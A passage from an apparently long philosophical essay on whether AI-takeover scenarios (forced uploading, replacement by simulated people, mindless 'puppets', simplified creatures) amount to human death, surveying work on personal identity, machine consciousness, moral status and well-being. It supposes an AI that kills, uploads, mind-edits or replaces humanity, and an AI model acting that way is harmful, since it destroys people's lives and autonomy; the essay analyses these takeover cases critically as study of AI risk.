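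Wiley and Koene (2015) reject the common opinion that gradual replacement preserves a person while scanning makes only a copy, and argue that the two methods are equivalent. Even if they are right, both methods might preserve you or both might kill you. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive destructive uploading, though he would hesitate to undergo it, and he is reasonably confident that they survive gradual uploading. If he is right to prefer the gradual method, an AI that cared about the particular people alive now would have a reason to upload them gradually, which the AI in Scanned didn't do.

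### Whether identity is what matters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being the same person may matter less than we assume. Suppose surgeons put each half of someone's brain in a different body, and both resulting people have much of the original person's mind. They are two people, so they can't both be identical to the original, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concluded that the original person is identical to neither. Yet the outcome hardly seems as bad as an ordinary death, since two people now carry on the original's memories and plans. He claimed that what matters is the original's relation to both of them, which he called R and which consists mainly of psychological continuity.

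Chalmers considers this the best reply to the story of BioDave and DigiDave. Perhaps Dave survives as both in the sense we have reason to care about, even if he is strictly identical to at most one. On this view, the uploads in Scanned could give us what matters in ordinary survival even if they aren't strictly us. The reply doesn't help in Newly made, because none of the new beings stands in relation R to anyone alive today. Parfit's claim therefore explains why the two cases differ so much from our point of view without settling who is identical to whom.

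*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who want to use technology to outgrow their biology combine two incompatible ideas. Their desire to live on makes sense only if identity is something beyond our physical and psychological features, as most of us instinctively feel. But they believe they would survive uploading because they take identity to be merely a pattern of such features. On that view, the article argues, following Parfit, personal survival doesn't matter. The dilemma mainly troubles people who want survival in the deeper sense, because relation R (psychological continuity and connectedness) is enough for anyone who only wants their projects and attachments to carry on.

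### Scans that nobody runs

Animalists would say that everyone in Records is dead. The psychological view seems to leave more room for survival, because Chalmers treats an upload built from an old brain scan much like an ordinary upload after a delay. An optimist could compare it to waking from a long coma. Chalmers extends this reasoning to people whom a very capable AI might reconstruct from videos, writings and the testimony of others.

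By this reasoning, the people in Records are in something like a coma for as long as their files stay readable. But nobody ever runs the files, and a permanent coma without experiences is no better for the patient than death. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* did not count it as killing if an AI preserves everyone's brains and later revives people, but that exception depends on people being revived. Records is therefore a case in which eight billion people have died.

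If somebody ran the files, the puzzles about Dave would return. Soares has asked what we should say if aliens bought several copies of you, waited billions of years before running any of them, or distorted your mind before restoring it. He accepts that the traditional concept of death becomes unreliable in such cases.

### Who counts as one of us

Sauchelli argues that the choice between animalism and the psychological view also changes what counts as an existential risk "to us". Writers on the subject generally want "us" to include descendants who evolve into a new species but to exclude dangerous AIs. One way to do this is to say that we are *Homo sapiens* or any other biological organisms properly related to it, for instance by ancestry and the ability to carry on our culture. Animalists can adopt this with a small change to their view, but Sauchelli is unsure whether such an open-ended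 category could be what we fundamentally are.

Someone who expects to survive uploading can't consistently define the risk as the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. An upload is not a biological organism, so the definition would count humanity as extinct once everyone had uploaded, even though this person thinks everyone survived. Sauchelli gives the example of an environmental collapse that forces people to replace most of their bodies with non-biological parts, perhaps until they can return to flesh. An animalist, who believes we are biological organisms, has to call this extinction. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would not, and suggests that they adopt a psychological view of survival and stop describing AI as a threat to us as members of *Homo sapiens*.

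A psychological view would also add dangers to the usual list. If continuous memory is essential to our survival, an event that cut everyone off from their memories could end us without harming anyone's body. In Reserve, an AI that erased its captives' memories might have killed them on this view, whereas an animalist would say they were still alive but had amnesia.

The two views also set different conditions for an artificial mind to be one of us. For an animalist, no non-biological AI could qualify. Some psychological theorists think the relevant mental states need living tissue, so they could count an AI as one of us only if it had experiences and the right biological material. Functionalists, who think minds depend on how a system's parts interact rather than on what the parts are made of, could accept a digital AI if it had the consciousness and mental continuity that make us what we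 are. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems qualify, mainly because it is not clear that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

A functionalist could therefore say that the new people in Newly made are some of us, even though everyone alive today is dead. Ordinary births and deaths also replace the whole population in little more than a century, and nobody calls that extinction. In Newly made, however, the AI kills everyone to bring about the replacement.

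### What philosophers and other people believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which philosophers gave their views on whether a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. Of the 1,017 who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% towards survival, and 18.4% gave some other answer. Opinion was closer on a teletransporter, a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, with 40.1% choosing death and 35.2% survival. Philosophers may have been more pessimistic about uploading partly because some doubt that software can have experiences, whereas the teletransporter's duplicate is flesh and blood.

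The same survey found 43.7% in favour of a psychological view of personal identity and only 19.1% in favour of a biological one, so the majority for death can't come from supporters of the biological view alone. A philosopher's theory of identity clearly matters to the answer but doesn't determine it. Chalmers reports that on the teletransporter question in the 2009 survey, supporters of a psychological view chose survival over death by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological view chose death over survival by 70% to 12%.

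These figures have a large selection problem. Only 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the 2020 survey. The uploading question was one of 60 extra questions, each given to a random sixth of the participants. Other participants could choose to answer it, and most of the answers came from these volunteers.

Evidence about other people is thinner, and most of it doesn't address survival. In one survey of 1,007 people, those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered were the least likely to approve morally of mind uploading, but someone can disapprove of uploading and still think they would survive it. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* comes closer to the question. In it, 43% of respondents claimed to care as much about themselves 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The survey's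 author found this baffling, wondered whether they would really treat a 1% risk of death today as no worse than a 1% risk to that simulated person, and called the data messy. People who answer a survey about freezing the dead for later revival are also probably more open to uploading than the public.

Soares says most people he meets doubt that an upload of them would be them. This is an impression from conversations, but it matches the majority view among philosophers. In a reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that he saw no plausible way for humanity to continue that didn't involve something he would squarely call death. He granted that aliens might restore us afterwards, but compared this to belief in an afterlife, which doesn't stop people from warning their friends of mortal danger.

 

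None of this settles what a person is, but it matters for Greenblatt's count of deaths, which depends on whether the uploaded people would accept the change on reflection. Philosophers have reflected on the question more than most people, and over half of those who answered call the result death. By his rule, Scanned might contain billions of deaths even if the uploads felt well.

Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave as they always did, few will still believe that the process kills anyone. The uploads in Scanned would presumably feel sure that they had survived, since they would remember going into the scanner and waking up. But a mere copy would have the same memories and be just as sure, so the uploads' confidence would not be evidence of whether they had survived.

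### If the uploads are the same people

If the uploads in Scanned are us, or are related to us in whatever way matters, then the AI has moved eight billion people somewhere they didn't choose to go and destroyed their bodies. That is a grave wrong, but it isn't mass killing.

A miserable simulation would be a disaster for whoever is in it, but the people alive now would suffer it only if the uploads are really them. In that case, they would live through whatever the AI has arranged, possibly for far longer than a human lifetime. Greenblatt's rule allows for this by also counting uploads as deaths when people reject the change because of what happens to them afterwards. Even if the simulation is pleasant, the AI still decides whether it continues, what it contains and whether anyone may leave.

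## Whether the replacements would have experiences and moral status

If the upload in Scanned has no experiences, it hardly matters whether she is the person who went into the scanner. The new people in Newly made and any software version of Simplified might also lack experiences. If no program can have experiences, all three cases are versions of Puppets, in which the figures would laugh, complain and talk about their weddings but experience nothing.

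### Functionalism and the replacement of neurons

Functionalists hold that pain is whatever state usually results from injury and makes a creature wince, pull away and want relief. Anything in such a state is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. The claim that uploaded minds would have experiences depends on a more specific view, that carrying out the right computations is enough for experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls this view computational functionalism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025).

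The best-known argument for functionalism uses the same operation as the argument about Dave's survival. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) uses it to argue that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have exactly the same experiences. A description of a system's organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on signals from outside. A brain and a network of chips could in principle fit the same description.

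Chalmers supposes that a silicon duplicate of you experiences nothing, and looks for an absurd consequence. Engineers could build a series of brains between yours and the duplicate's, each with a few more neurons replaced by chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did. Since there is experience at one end of the series and none at the other, it must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually along the way. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch off someone's entire experience, and no known fundamental law of nature has a jump of that kind.

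If experience fades as a brain's neurons are gradually replaced with silicon, then someone partway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has faded experiences. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences a tepid pink, and he complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Because his brain has the same organisation as yours, he says everything you would say and reasons as well as you do. He is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the silicon duplicate has experiences too.

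A second version of the argument concerns the kind of experience the duplicate has. Suppose it saw blue where you see red. Somewhere in the series, two brains would have to differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth in your head as a backup, with a switch. Each time she flicked it, the apple in front of you would go from looking red to looking blue, or back, but you would notice nothing, because your brain would process everything as before. If Chalmers is right that this is too implausible to believe, the uploads in Scanned would see and taste things as they did before, provided the AI copied their brains finely enough.

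The philosopher John Searle instead imagined that as the chips went in, you would feel yourself going blind and want to cry out, while your voice calmly reported seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the system for this panic to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. Joe also lacks the impaired reasoning of patients who deny that they are blind.

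Other critics dispute the inference that Joe's predicament is impossible. Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material, it will change as the material changes, and a person can undergo a change of experience without experiencing the change. Joe's testimony can't settle the matter, since anyone who doubts that silicon speakers feel what they describe will also doubt Joe. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, avoids the conclusion by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure. These replies show that a person can consistently reject the argument, but they don't make Joe's predicament any more plausible, and I think the argument keeps most of its force.

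A more important limit here is that the argument covers only duplicates with the same fine-grained organisation. Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and their neighbouring cells to have that organisation.

### The case for living bodies

Searle used the name biological naturalism for his view that conscious states are higher-level features of the brain's biology. Seth uses it for the claim that only living things, though perhaps not all of them, have experiences.

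Anil Seth argues that simulating a brain would produce experience only if experience consists in computation. A computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't get wet, and one that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything. Someone might object that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it, which is the position of the uploads in Scanned. Seth answers that this assumes the simulated person can feel anything. A commenter quoted in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* has a better objection, which is that a simulated calculator really does add, because adding is a computation. The rainstorm example therefore can't show that a simulated brain would lack experience unless we already know that experience is more like rain than like addition.

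Seth also doubts that chips could copy neurons closely enough for the replacement argument to begin. In an example he takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao, neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Another study found that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the signalling a chip is supposed to copy also helps keep the cell alive. If the half-silicon brain would work and behave differently, we don't have to explain how experience could fade while everything else stayed the same.

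A functionalist can reply that a program could keep track of nitric oxide and metabolism as well, and that a very capable AI might manage what human engineers can't. This would answer Cao but not Seth, because Seth doesn't accept that a more detailed simulation is any closer to the real thing unless computation is enough for consciousness.

Seth's positive case starts from the idea that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Some of these predictions concern the body itself, such as its temperature and blood pressure, and serve to keep it within the limits of survival. On this account, emotions and moods are how that regulation feels. This self-maintenance extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own material. A computer, like a car factory, produces things other than itself. Seth concludes that an artificial system would probably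 have to be alive in some relevant sense before it could have experiences, although it might not need to be made of carbon.

The account helps explain why our experiences feel the way they do, and why so many involve hunger, fear and comfort, but it is less convincing as a reason why nothing else could have experiences. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on the paper, takes the view seriously but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can convincingly limit which materials could support consciousness. Seth says that his case isn't conclusive and may be entirely wrong.

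Other theories favour neither side. According to integrated information theory, experience depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system, so the wiring of the hardware matters, but the program it runs does not. On this theory, experience doesn't require living tissue, but a perfect brain simulation on conventional chips might still have no experiences.

These views rank the test cases very differently. For a computational functionalist, the people in Scanned and Newly made have experiences as rich as ours. If Seth is right, the beings in both cases probably have no experiences, and the corgi-like creatures of AI 2027 are much better candidates than even an upload that preserves every memory, because they have living bodies.

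### Why cheapness matters

Functionalism doesn't imply that everything that looks human has experiences. Chalmers's principle applies to systems that share the inner organisation of a brain, and an AI trying to save resources has a reason to leave most of that organisation out of the replacements.

An actor playing a man with a broken leg is conscious, but he can scream, sweat and clutch at the right place without the fracture, the nerve signals from it or the pain. Similarly, if an AI's residual care for humans has fixed on smiling faces or approving remarks, it can produce those in whatever way uses the fewest resources, whether or not any feeling lies behind them.

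Schwitzgebel and Pober argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026) that outward signs of consciousness are not good evidence of experience in a machine designed to reproduce those signs for an audience. We usually infer that other people have experiences because this best explains how they behave. The machine's design already explains its behavior, much as mimicry explains why a harmless fly has a wasp's stripes but no sting. The machine might still be conscious, but we would need other grounds for thinking so.

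Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, shows how far the outward signs can carry something. He wants to forecast how many AI systems will look like candidates for moral concern, and he openly leaves aside whether they have experiences. He scores a system from 1 to 3 on each of five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, getting about in an environment, learning, and general intelligence. If $n$ is the total, its "mindedness" is

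$$\frac{n^2}{225}$$

which reaches 100% when $n$ is 15. A well-made puppet could score 13 or more, which is at least 75%. A newborn baby might score 7, or 22%, and hardly anyone doubts that babies have experiences.

Scanned could turn into Puppets without any visible event. To save computation, an AI running eight billion uploads might replace the detailed simulation of each brain with a smaller program that had learned to predict what the upload would say and do. The uploads would still greet each other and report that nothing had changed. But the smaller programs wouldn't share the brain's fine-grained organisation, so Chalmers's argument would no longer give any reason to believe those reports.

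However, some replacements might have experiences. Seth allows that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some kinds of intelligence. If so, the easiest way to produce a figure that grieves convincingly for thirty years in unscripted conversations may be to build something that actually grieves. Soares's puppets only have to dance and utter novel sentences, which is much easier. How much of an inner life an imitation needs probably depends on how demanding its audience is, and an AI satisfying a leftover drive might not be demanding at all.

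### Looking inside for indicators

Since behaviour can mislead, some researchers look at how a system works. In 2023 nineteen philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, published a report on how to do this, which two of them summarised in a guest post, *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023). The method is to identify the kinds of processing that matter according to leading scientific theories of consciousness, then check whether a given system does them. Finding one of these indicators should raise your confidence that the system is conscious, by an amount that depends on how plausible you find the theory behind it. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), by Butlin, Long and colleagues, presents the method in a journal article.

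The table outlines how it applies to two designs. The emulation is a neuron-by-neuron simulation of someone's whole brain, connected to a simulated body in a rich environment, as in Scanned. The shallow imitator is a program that chooses the most human-looking next gesture and remark, which is one way to build a puppet.

| Source of the indicator | What to look for | Full brain emulation | Shallow imitator |
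|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | Later stages of perception feed back into earlier ones | Present, copied from the brain | Could be absent |
| Global workspace theory | Specialised subsystems share information through a common space of limited capacity | Present if the brain has one | Not needed for the display |
| Higher-order theories | The system monitors its own perceptions and judges which to trust | Present | It need only talk as if it did |
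| Attention schema theory | The system has a model of its own attention | Present | Probably absent |
| Predictive processing | Perception works by predicting signals and correcting errors | Present if the brain works that way | It may predict human behaviour, which isn't the same as perceiving |
| Agency and embodiment | The system pursues its own goals flexibly and models how its actions change what it senses | Present while the simulated body works | Absent if the figure only performs |

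A faithful emulation of a human brain would almost automatically meet the criteria for experience and moral status, whichever theory is right, because it does whatever the brain does that matters. A simplified being might behave identically to the emulation in social settings and still differ from it on nearly every criterion.

Scientific American reported that the 2023 authors assumed computational functionalism from the start, so the emulation's high score can't reassure a biological naturalist, who thinks the table lists the wrong things. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* makes the same objection to the method and questions whether we can judge any particular AI conscious. Developers could also game the score. According to The Debrief's *We Need a Way to Detect Conscious AI Before It's Too Late*, the researchers accept that even the computational features could be built into a system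 that remains unconscious, so they want several independent indicators.

Asking the replacements whether they are conscious would be of little use. The blog post *The New AI Consciousness Paper* makes this point about chatbots. They learn from text by conscious humans, which inclines them to claim consciousness, and their makers then train them to deny it. An AI that controlled the replacements could make them give any answer it chose.

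### What specialists expected in 2025

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is the most detailed survey of opinion on software minds. In February and March 2025, Lucius Caviola of Oxford and Bradford Saad of Cambridge asked 67 people for probability estimates and their reasons. Of these, 18 worked on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research and policy, 7 were professional forecasters, 20 were academics in philosophy, cognitive science and other fields, and 4 claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, including brain simulations and AI systems, and told participants to count only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

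| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone or anything ever create them? | 73% |
| Will they exist by 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |

The 90% figure for possibility bears most directly on Scanned and Newly made. Participants judged brain simulations the type of system most likely to support experience, although they expected machine-learning systems to come first. Because the 90% covers every kind of computer system, the probability for brain simulations alone can't coherently be higher. The figure also concerns whether some computer could have experiences, not whether the particular program that an indifferent AI chose to run would have them.

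The later figures are harder to apply because many participants lowered their forecasts to allow for a catastrophe happening first, such as human extinction or loss of control. This was the barrier they mentioned most often. One comment suggested that AI systems that had disempowered humanity might try to become conscious out of curiosity, or might create digital minds for some other reason. Another suggested that a superintelligent AI might have no reason to.

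Caviola and Saad recruited through networks in which people already think about digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find the idea plausible and important. The median answer for 2040 was 50.5% among digital-minds researchers, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters. The 90% is best read as the opinion of a group already inclined to take software minds seriously. The reasons Caviola and Saad collected for it include the gradual replacement of neurons.

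### What would make the replacements matter

Burning a painting may wrong its owner but not the painting, because the painting has no moral status. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for moral status, and the replacements could meet some but not others.

Experience is the most widely accepted ground for moral status. Seth mentions a long tradition on which being conscious is enough, and notes that some arguments extend this to beings whose experiences never feel good or bad. Others think that a being matters only if it has welfare, meaning that its life can go better or worse for it. Pleasure and suffering clearly affect welfare. Some philosophers think that getting what one wants does too, in which case a being with strong desires and no experiences might have welfare. Shiller describes whether welfare requires experience as an open debate, while most of Caviola and Saad's participants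 doubted that a computer system could have welfare without experience.

Agency may also be a basis for moral status. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that an AI might come to deserve moral consideration through either consciousness or what they call robust agency, the ability to pursue goals through one's own beliefs, desires and plans, perhaps including reflection on those desires. They think there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will qualify in one of these ways in the near future, but they don't claim that any already does.

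Philosophers usually use "personhood" to mean a fuller moral status, held by beings who can reason and who understand themselves as having a life to lead. A person has a claim to run her own life as well as a claim to be spared pain. The creatures in Simplified might have experiences and welfare without being persons, as many people think is true of animals. How much that would lower the worth of their lives is a separate question.

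Puppets by stipulation have no experiences, so on most views they have no moral status. Agency might give them moral status if they had real desires of their own, but in Soares's parable the dances satisfy the AI's drives and the dancers want nothing. If puppets did have lasting goals and could reflect on them, anyone who holds that agency is enough for moral status would have to accept that they mattered, even without experiences.

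For Newly made, the most direct argument is in the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argue that if one being deserves less consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. Some possible AIs would differ from humans in no relevant respect, so they would deserve as much consideration as humans do. A biological naturalist can accept the principle and say that a lack of experience is a relevant difference, so the argument doesn't settle whether software can have experiences. It does refute the idea that simulated people with full human minds would count for less simply because they were artificial.

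Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue against the idea that a creator may treat its creatures as it likes because they would otherwise not exist. They imagine a couple who have a child only on the condition that they will kill him painlessly when he is nine. His nine happy years don't make the killing acceptable. By the same reasoning, the AI in Newly made couldn't justify deleting its simulated people by pointing out that it made them.

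Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom start from equality between software minds and ours, and ask whether software minds might have stronger claims. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) describes "super-beneficiaries", which would turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. They might need very little to live on, think much faster than we do or feel pleasures more intense than any human's. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish this from having a higher moral status, since a being can gain more from a resource without mattering more in itself. If such minds are possible, an AI's replacements for humanity could use few resources and still contain more well-being than the people they replaced. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants doubted that beings with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years of the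 first digital minds.

### A Disneyland with no children

A mistake about experience could be very hard to detect from outside. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an advanced civilisation might come to contain no experience, even without a takeover. Uploads compete for work in an economy where they can copy and edit themselves. Those that remove unprofitable traits, such as playfulness or affection, outcompete the rest. Eventually, specialised modules may do the work more efficiently than whole minds. If only whole minds roughly like ours have experiences, experience could disappear while the economy and technology kept advancing. Bostrom calls this a Disneyland without children, because nobody would be there to enjoy the results.

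Soares's puppet shows are a stranger version of Bostrom's machinery, which at least serves somebody's goals. The puppets exist only to satisfy a drive left over from training. The trouble with both worlds is that nothing in them is good for anyone. Someone who thinks beauty or knowledge has value even if nobody ever perceives it could find a little value in either world. But most people want an impressive future for reasons that assume somebody will live in it.

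The image also makes Chosen uploading look less safe than the other cases suggest. Free people who moved into simulations could gradually bring about Bostrom's outcome themselves by making profitable edits to their minds, if they were wrong about which parts of a mind are needed for experience. They could at least stop and investigate, while the people in Scanned would depend on whether the AI cared.

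Visitors to such a place might find it very hard to believe that it was empty. Seth expects that AI systems will soon seem conscious to us whatever we believe about them, just as two equal lines in a familiar optical illusion still look unequal after we measure them. He thinks we would then have no good option. If we cared about these systems, we would give them concern that other beings need. If we trained ourselves to ignore their apparent suffering, we might become callous about real suffering. The humans in Reserve could face this choice every day if the AI gave them imitation neighbours to fill out the population.

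### Status and loss

If functionalism is true and the AI in Newly made does its work carefully, the simulated people have full human minds and therefore the same moral status as anyone now alive. It would be wrong to torment them. If human survivors or aliens later defeated the AI, they couldn't simply switch off the simulation, because that would be another mass killing of innocent people.

None of this shows that replacing us with them was acceptable. If a simulated woman matters as much as you do, the AI may not kill either of you to make the other, so her equal status is a reason to object to replacement. Concluding that nothing was lost also requires the premise that people are interchangeable, so that a new good life makes up for the loss of an old one. Some ways of adding up the value of the future assume this, which is how Greaves's measure can avoid counting Newly made as an existential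 catastrophe if the AI creates enough happy people. But that premise comes from a theory about total value, and the fact that each person matters for her own sake doesn't support it. Parents who have another child after one dies love the new child without believing that the birth makes up for the death.

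## How much a simplified life is worth

If the beings in Simplified have mostly pleasant experiences, they may have moral status. But we still wouldn't know how good their lives are, or how much of what people hoped for from the future has been lost.

The AI could simplify a mind by lowering its intelligence, shortening its memory or narrowing its range of feeling. It could also leave out close relationships, ambition or the wish for anything new. The corgi-like creatures of AI 2027 seem to lack most of these, since they watch readouts all day and approve of everything. Whether they are worse off for it depends on what well-being consists of.

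### What each cut would cost

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists think well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy.

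These theories seldom conflict in ordinary life. Most people, for example, enjoy having friends, want them and would put friendship on a list of good things. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the long-run future could be, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that this agreement depends on present circumstances. A civilisation that could design minds might make some that feel bliss but have no knowledge or friends, and others that get everything they want but have few good experiences. A powerful AI could do the same. The table shows what each theory implies if the AI designs a mind without a given ability from the start.

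| What the AI leaves out | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | No loss if the pleasure stays the same | No loss if the mind wants only what it can understand, and gets it | Less knowledge and achievement |
| Memory | No loss, since a forgotten pleasure was still a pleasure | A loss only if the mind wants things that take years | No long friendships, and little learning |
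| Range of feeling | A gain if only bad feelings go, a loss if the strongest pleasures go too | No loss unless the mind wants to feel more | Probably a loss of deep love and the appreciation of beauty |
| Close relationships | No loss if something else is as pleasant | No loss if the mind doesn't want company | A large loss |
| Ambition | Often a gain, because there is less disappointment | Fewer frustrated desires, but fewer satisfied ones | Less achievement |
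| Need for novelty | A gain, because the best pleasure can repeat forever | No loss if the mind wants repetition | Less discovery and growth |

The hedonism and desire columns show very little loss. Anyone who is sure that these cuts would be terrible must either accept something like an objective list theory or think that the simple versions of hedonism and desire theory need amending.

The verdicts would change if the AI removed the same abilities from living people, as it might in Reserve. A composer who loses her ambition fails to get something she wanted for most of her life. A desire theorist who evaluates whole lives can count that as a loss even if the composer no longer minds.

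### The satisfied pig

The hedonist Jeremy Bentham held that one pleasure was better than another only if it was longer or more intense. Thomas Carlyle called this a philosophy of swine, since it put the pleasures of a pig on the same scale as those of a reader of Shakespeare. John Stuart Mill, himself a utilitarian, answered in 1863 that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig. He thought some pleasures were of a higher quality, and that we could identify them by asking people who had experienced both kinds.

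The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder version of the problem, in which a soul waiting in heaven can choose eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster, which feels a faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. If an average hour of the human life held a million times as much pleasure as an hour of the oyster's, the oyster's life would contain more total pleasure after eighty million years. Many people would still choose the human life however long the oyster lived, but some hedonists are prepared to choose the oyster.

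Mill's test works badly for Simplified. Nobody has been both a pig and a person, and a human who tries to imagine a pig's life probably imagines how bored a human would be in a sty. The simplified minds can't judge either, because they have never known a life like ours. Memories of childhood may be the closest evidence we have, and few adults wish they had remained four years old, however happy they were then. But they make that judgement with an adult's interests.

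Critics also doubt that Mill remained a hedonist. If a life of reading Shakespeare is better than a pig's life because it is nobler, then something other than pleasantness seems to make it better. A hedonist can reply that nobility adds to the pleasantness, but it is hard to see how. Mill's answer is more natural for someone who already accepts an objective list theory of well-being.

### Wanting only what is on offer

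Desire theorists have long worried about people who are satisfied because they don't know of anything better. In one standard example, an orphan has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is offered the chance to become a cook or a gardener but stays, because he has no idea what those lives would be like. His choice is poor evidence that the monastery is best for him. Many desire theorists therefore give weight to what people would want if they were fully informed.

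This helps the monk, who could learn about gardening and come to want it, but not a creature whose mind can't take in the alternative. An AI could enlarge the creature's mind until it understood poetry, but then the preference for poetry would belong to the enlarged mind. The encyclopedia's version of the theory also counts only desires that someone actually has, so giving the creature a book that it would want under other conditions doesn't benefit it.

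We also can't measure the worth of a life just by adding up its satisfied desires. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. Taking the drug produces thousands of satisfied desires, yet nobody has a reason to start. An AI could similarly make its creatures crave the sight of a green light a hundred times a day, and show them one each time. We can avoid this result by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, but the creatures may not have any such desires.

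In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, a state produces contentment by similar means. Technicians deprive lowest-caste embryos of oxygen, nurses use electric shocks to teach infants to dislike books and flowers, and adults take a drug called soma when they feel sad. *Utopic Nightmares*, a post about editing human emotions, remarks that this world mostly seems perfect to its own people and flawed to us. The state would have made its citizens content with almost anything, so their contentment is little evidence of whether their lives are good or bad.

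Huxley's lowest caste can complain that the state stunted them as embryos, when they would otherwise have grown into ordinary people. The beings in Simplified have no such complaint, because if the AI had built a full mind instead of a given simple one, the full mind would presumably have been somebody else. The simple being has not lost abilities it would otherwise have had, and if its life is worth living, it is hard to see how creating it wronged it. The objection has to concern what the AI did to us, or how much good the resulting world contains.

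Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people might engineer their own preferences, and those of their offspring, so that they are highly satisfied with tragically mediocre circumstances.

Objective-list theorists can say that such lives lack something, but critics call this élitist because it seems to imply that knowledge is good for someone who neither wants nor enjoys it. One reply combines the theories, so that friendship or knowledge benefits people only when they also enjoy it or want it. On this view, a readout-watcher would not benefit from a library, but its life would still lack goods that ours contain. Another view is that a good life depends on perfecting one's nature. The readout-watcher falls short if the relevant nature is human, but if each kind of creature has its own standard, the AI could design a creature that meets its standard perfectly by approving of readouts.

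### One best day, repeated

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that an AI with almost all human values could still make the future almost worthless if it lacked just one. His example is a mind without boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. On a page of *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares describe the same future as a single "best" day, repeated forever. They think this is unlikely, because engineers who could give an AI every good value except novelty could almost surely stop it from acting before its values were complete.

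In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not keep a being out of such a rut, even though exploring is useful. An agent interested only in results explores while it expects to find something better, then repeats the best method it has found. Boredom made our ancestors explore, but we now want new things for their own sake, and other minds need not share that wish.

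He also tries to define the kind of novelty we want. We don't mind that breathing is repetitive or that thinking always uses the same brain, but we would mind playing one level of a video game forever, even if the pixels changed colour slightly. Roughly, an activity is new to us if we can still learn something from it. An AI's idea of variety might be much less demanding. The lines in Soares's puppet shows are all different, but they might all be variations on the same remark.

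Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a model of how one gap could do so much damage. Perhaps the value of a future is more like a product of several factors than a sum:

$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n$$

Each $x$ is a score from 0 to 1 for something like happiness, freedom or diversity. If a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on novelty, its average score is 0.73, but the product is only about 0.03. If novelty scores zero, the product is zero. Even if nobody deliberately reduces a factor, five independent factors that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 have an expected product of $(1/2)^5$, or about 0.03.

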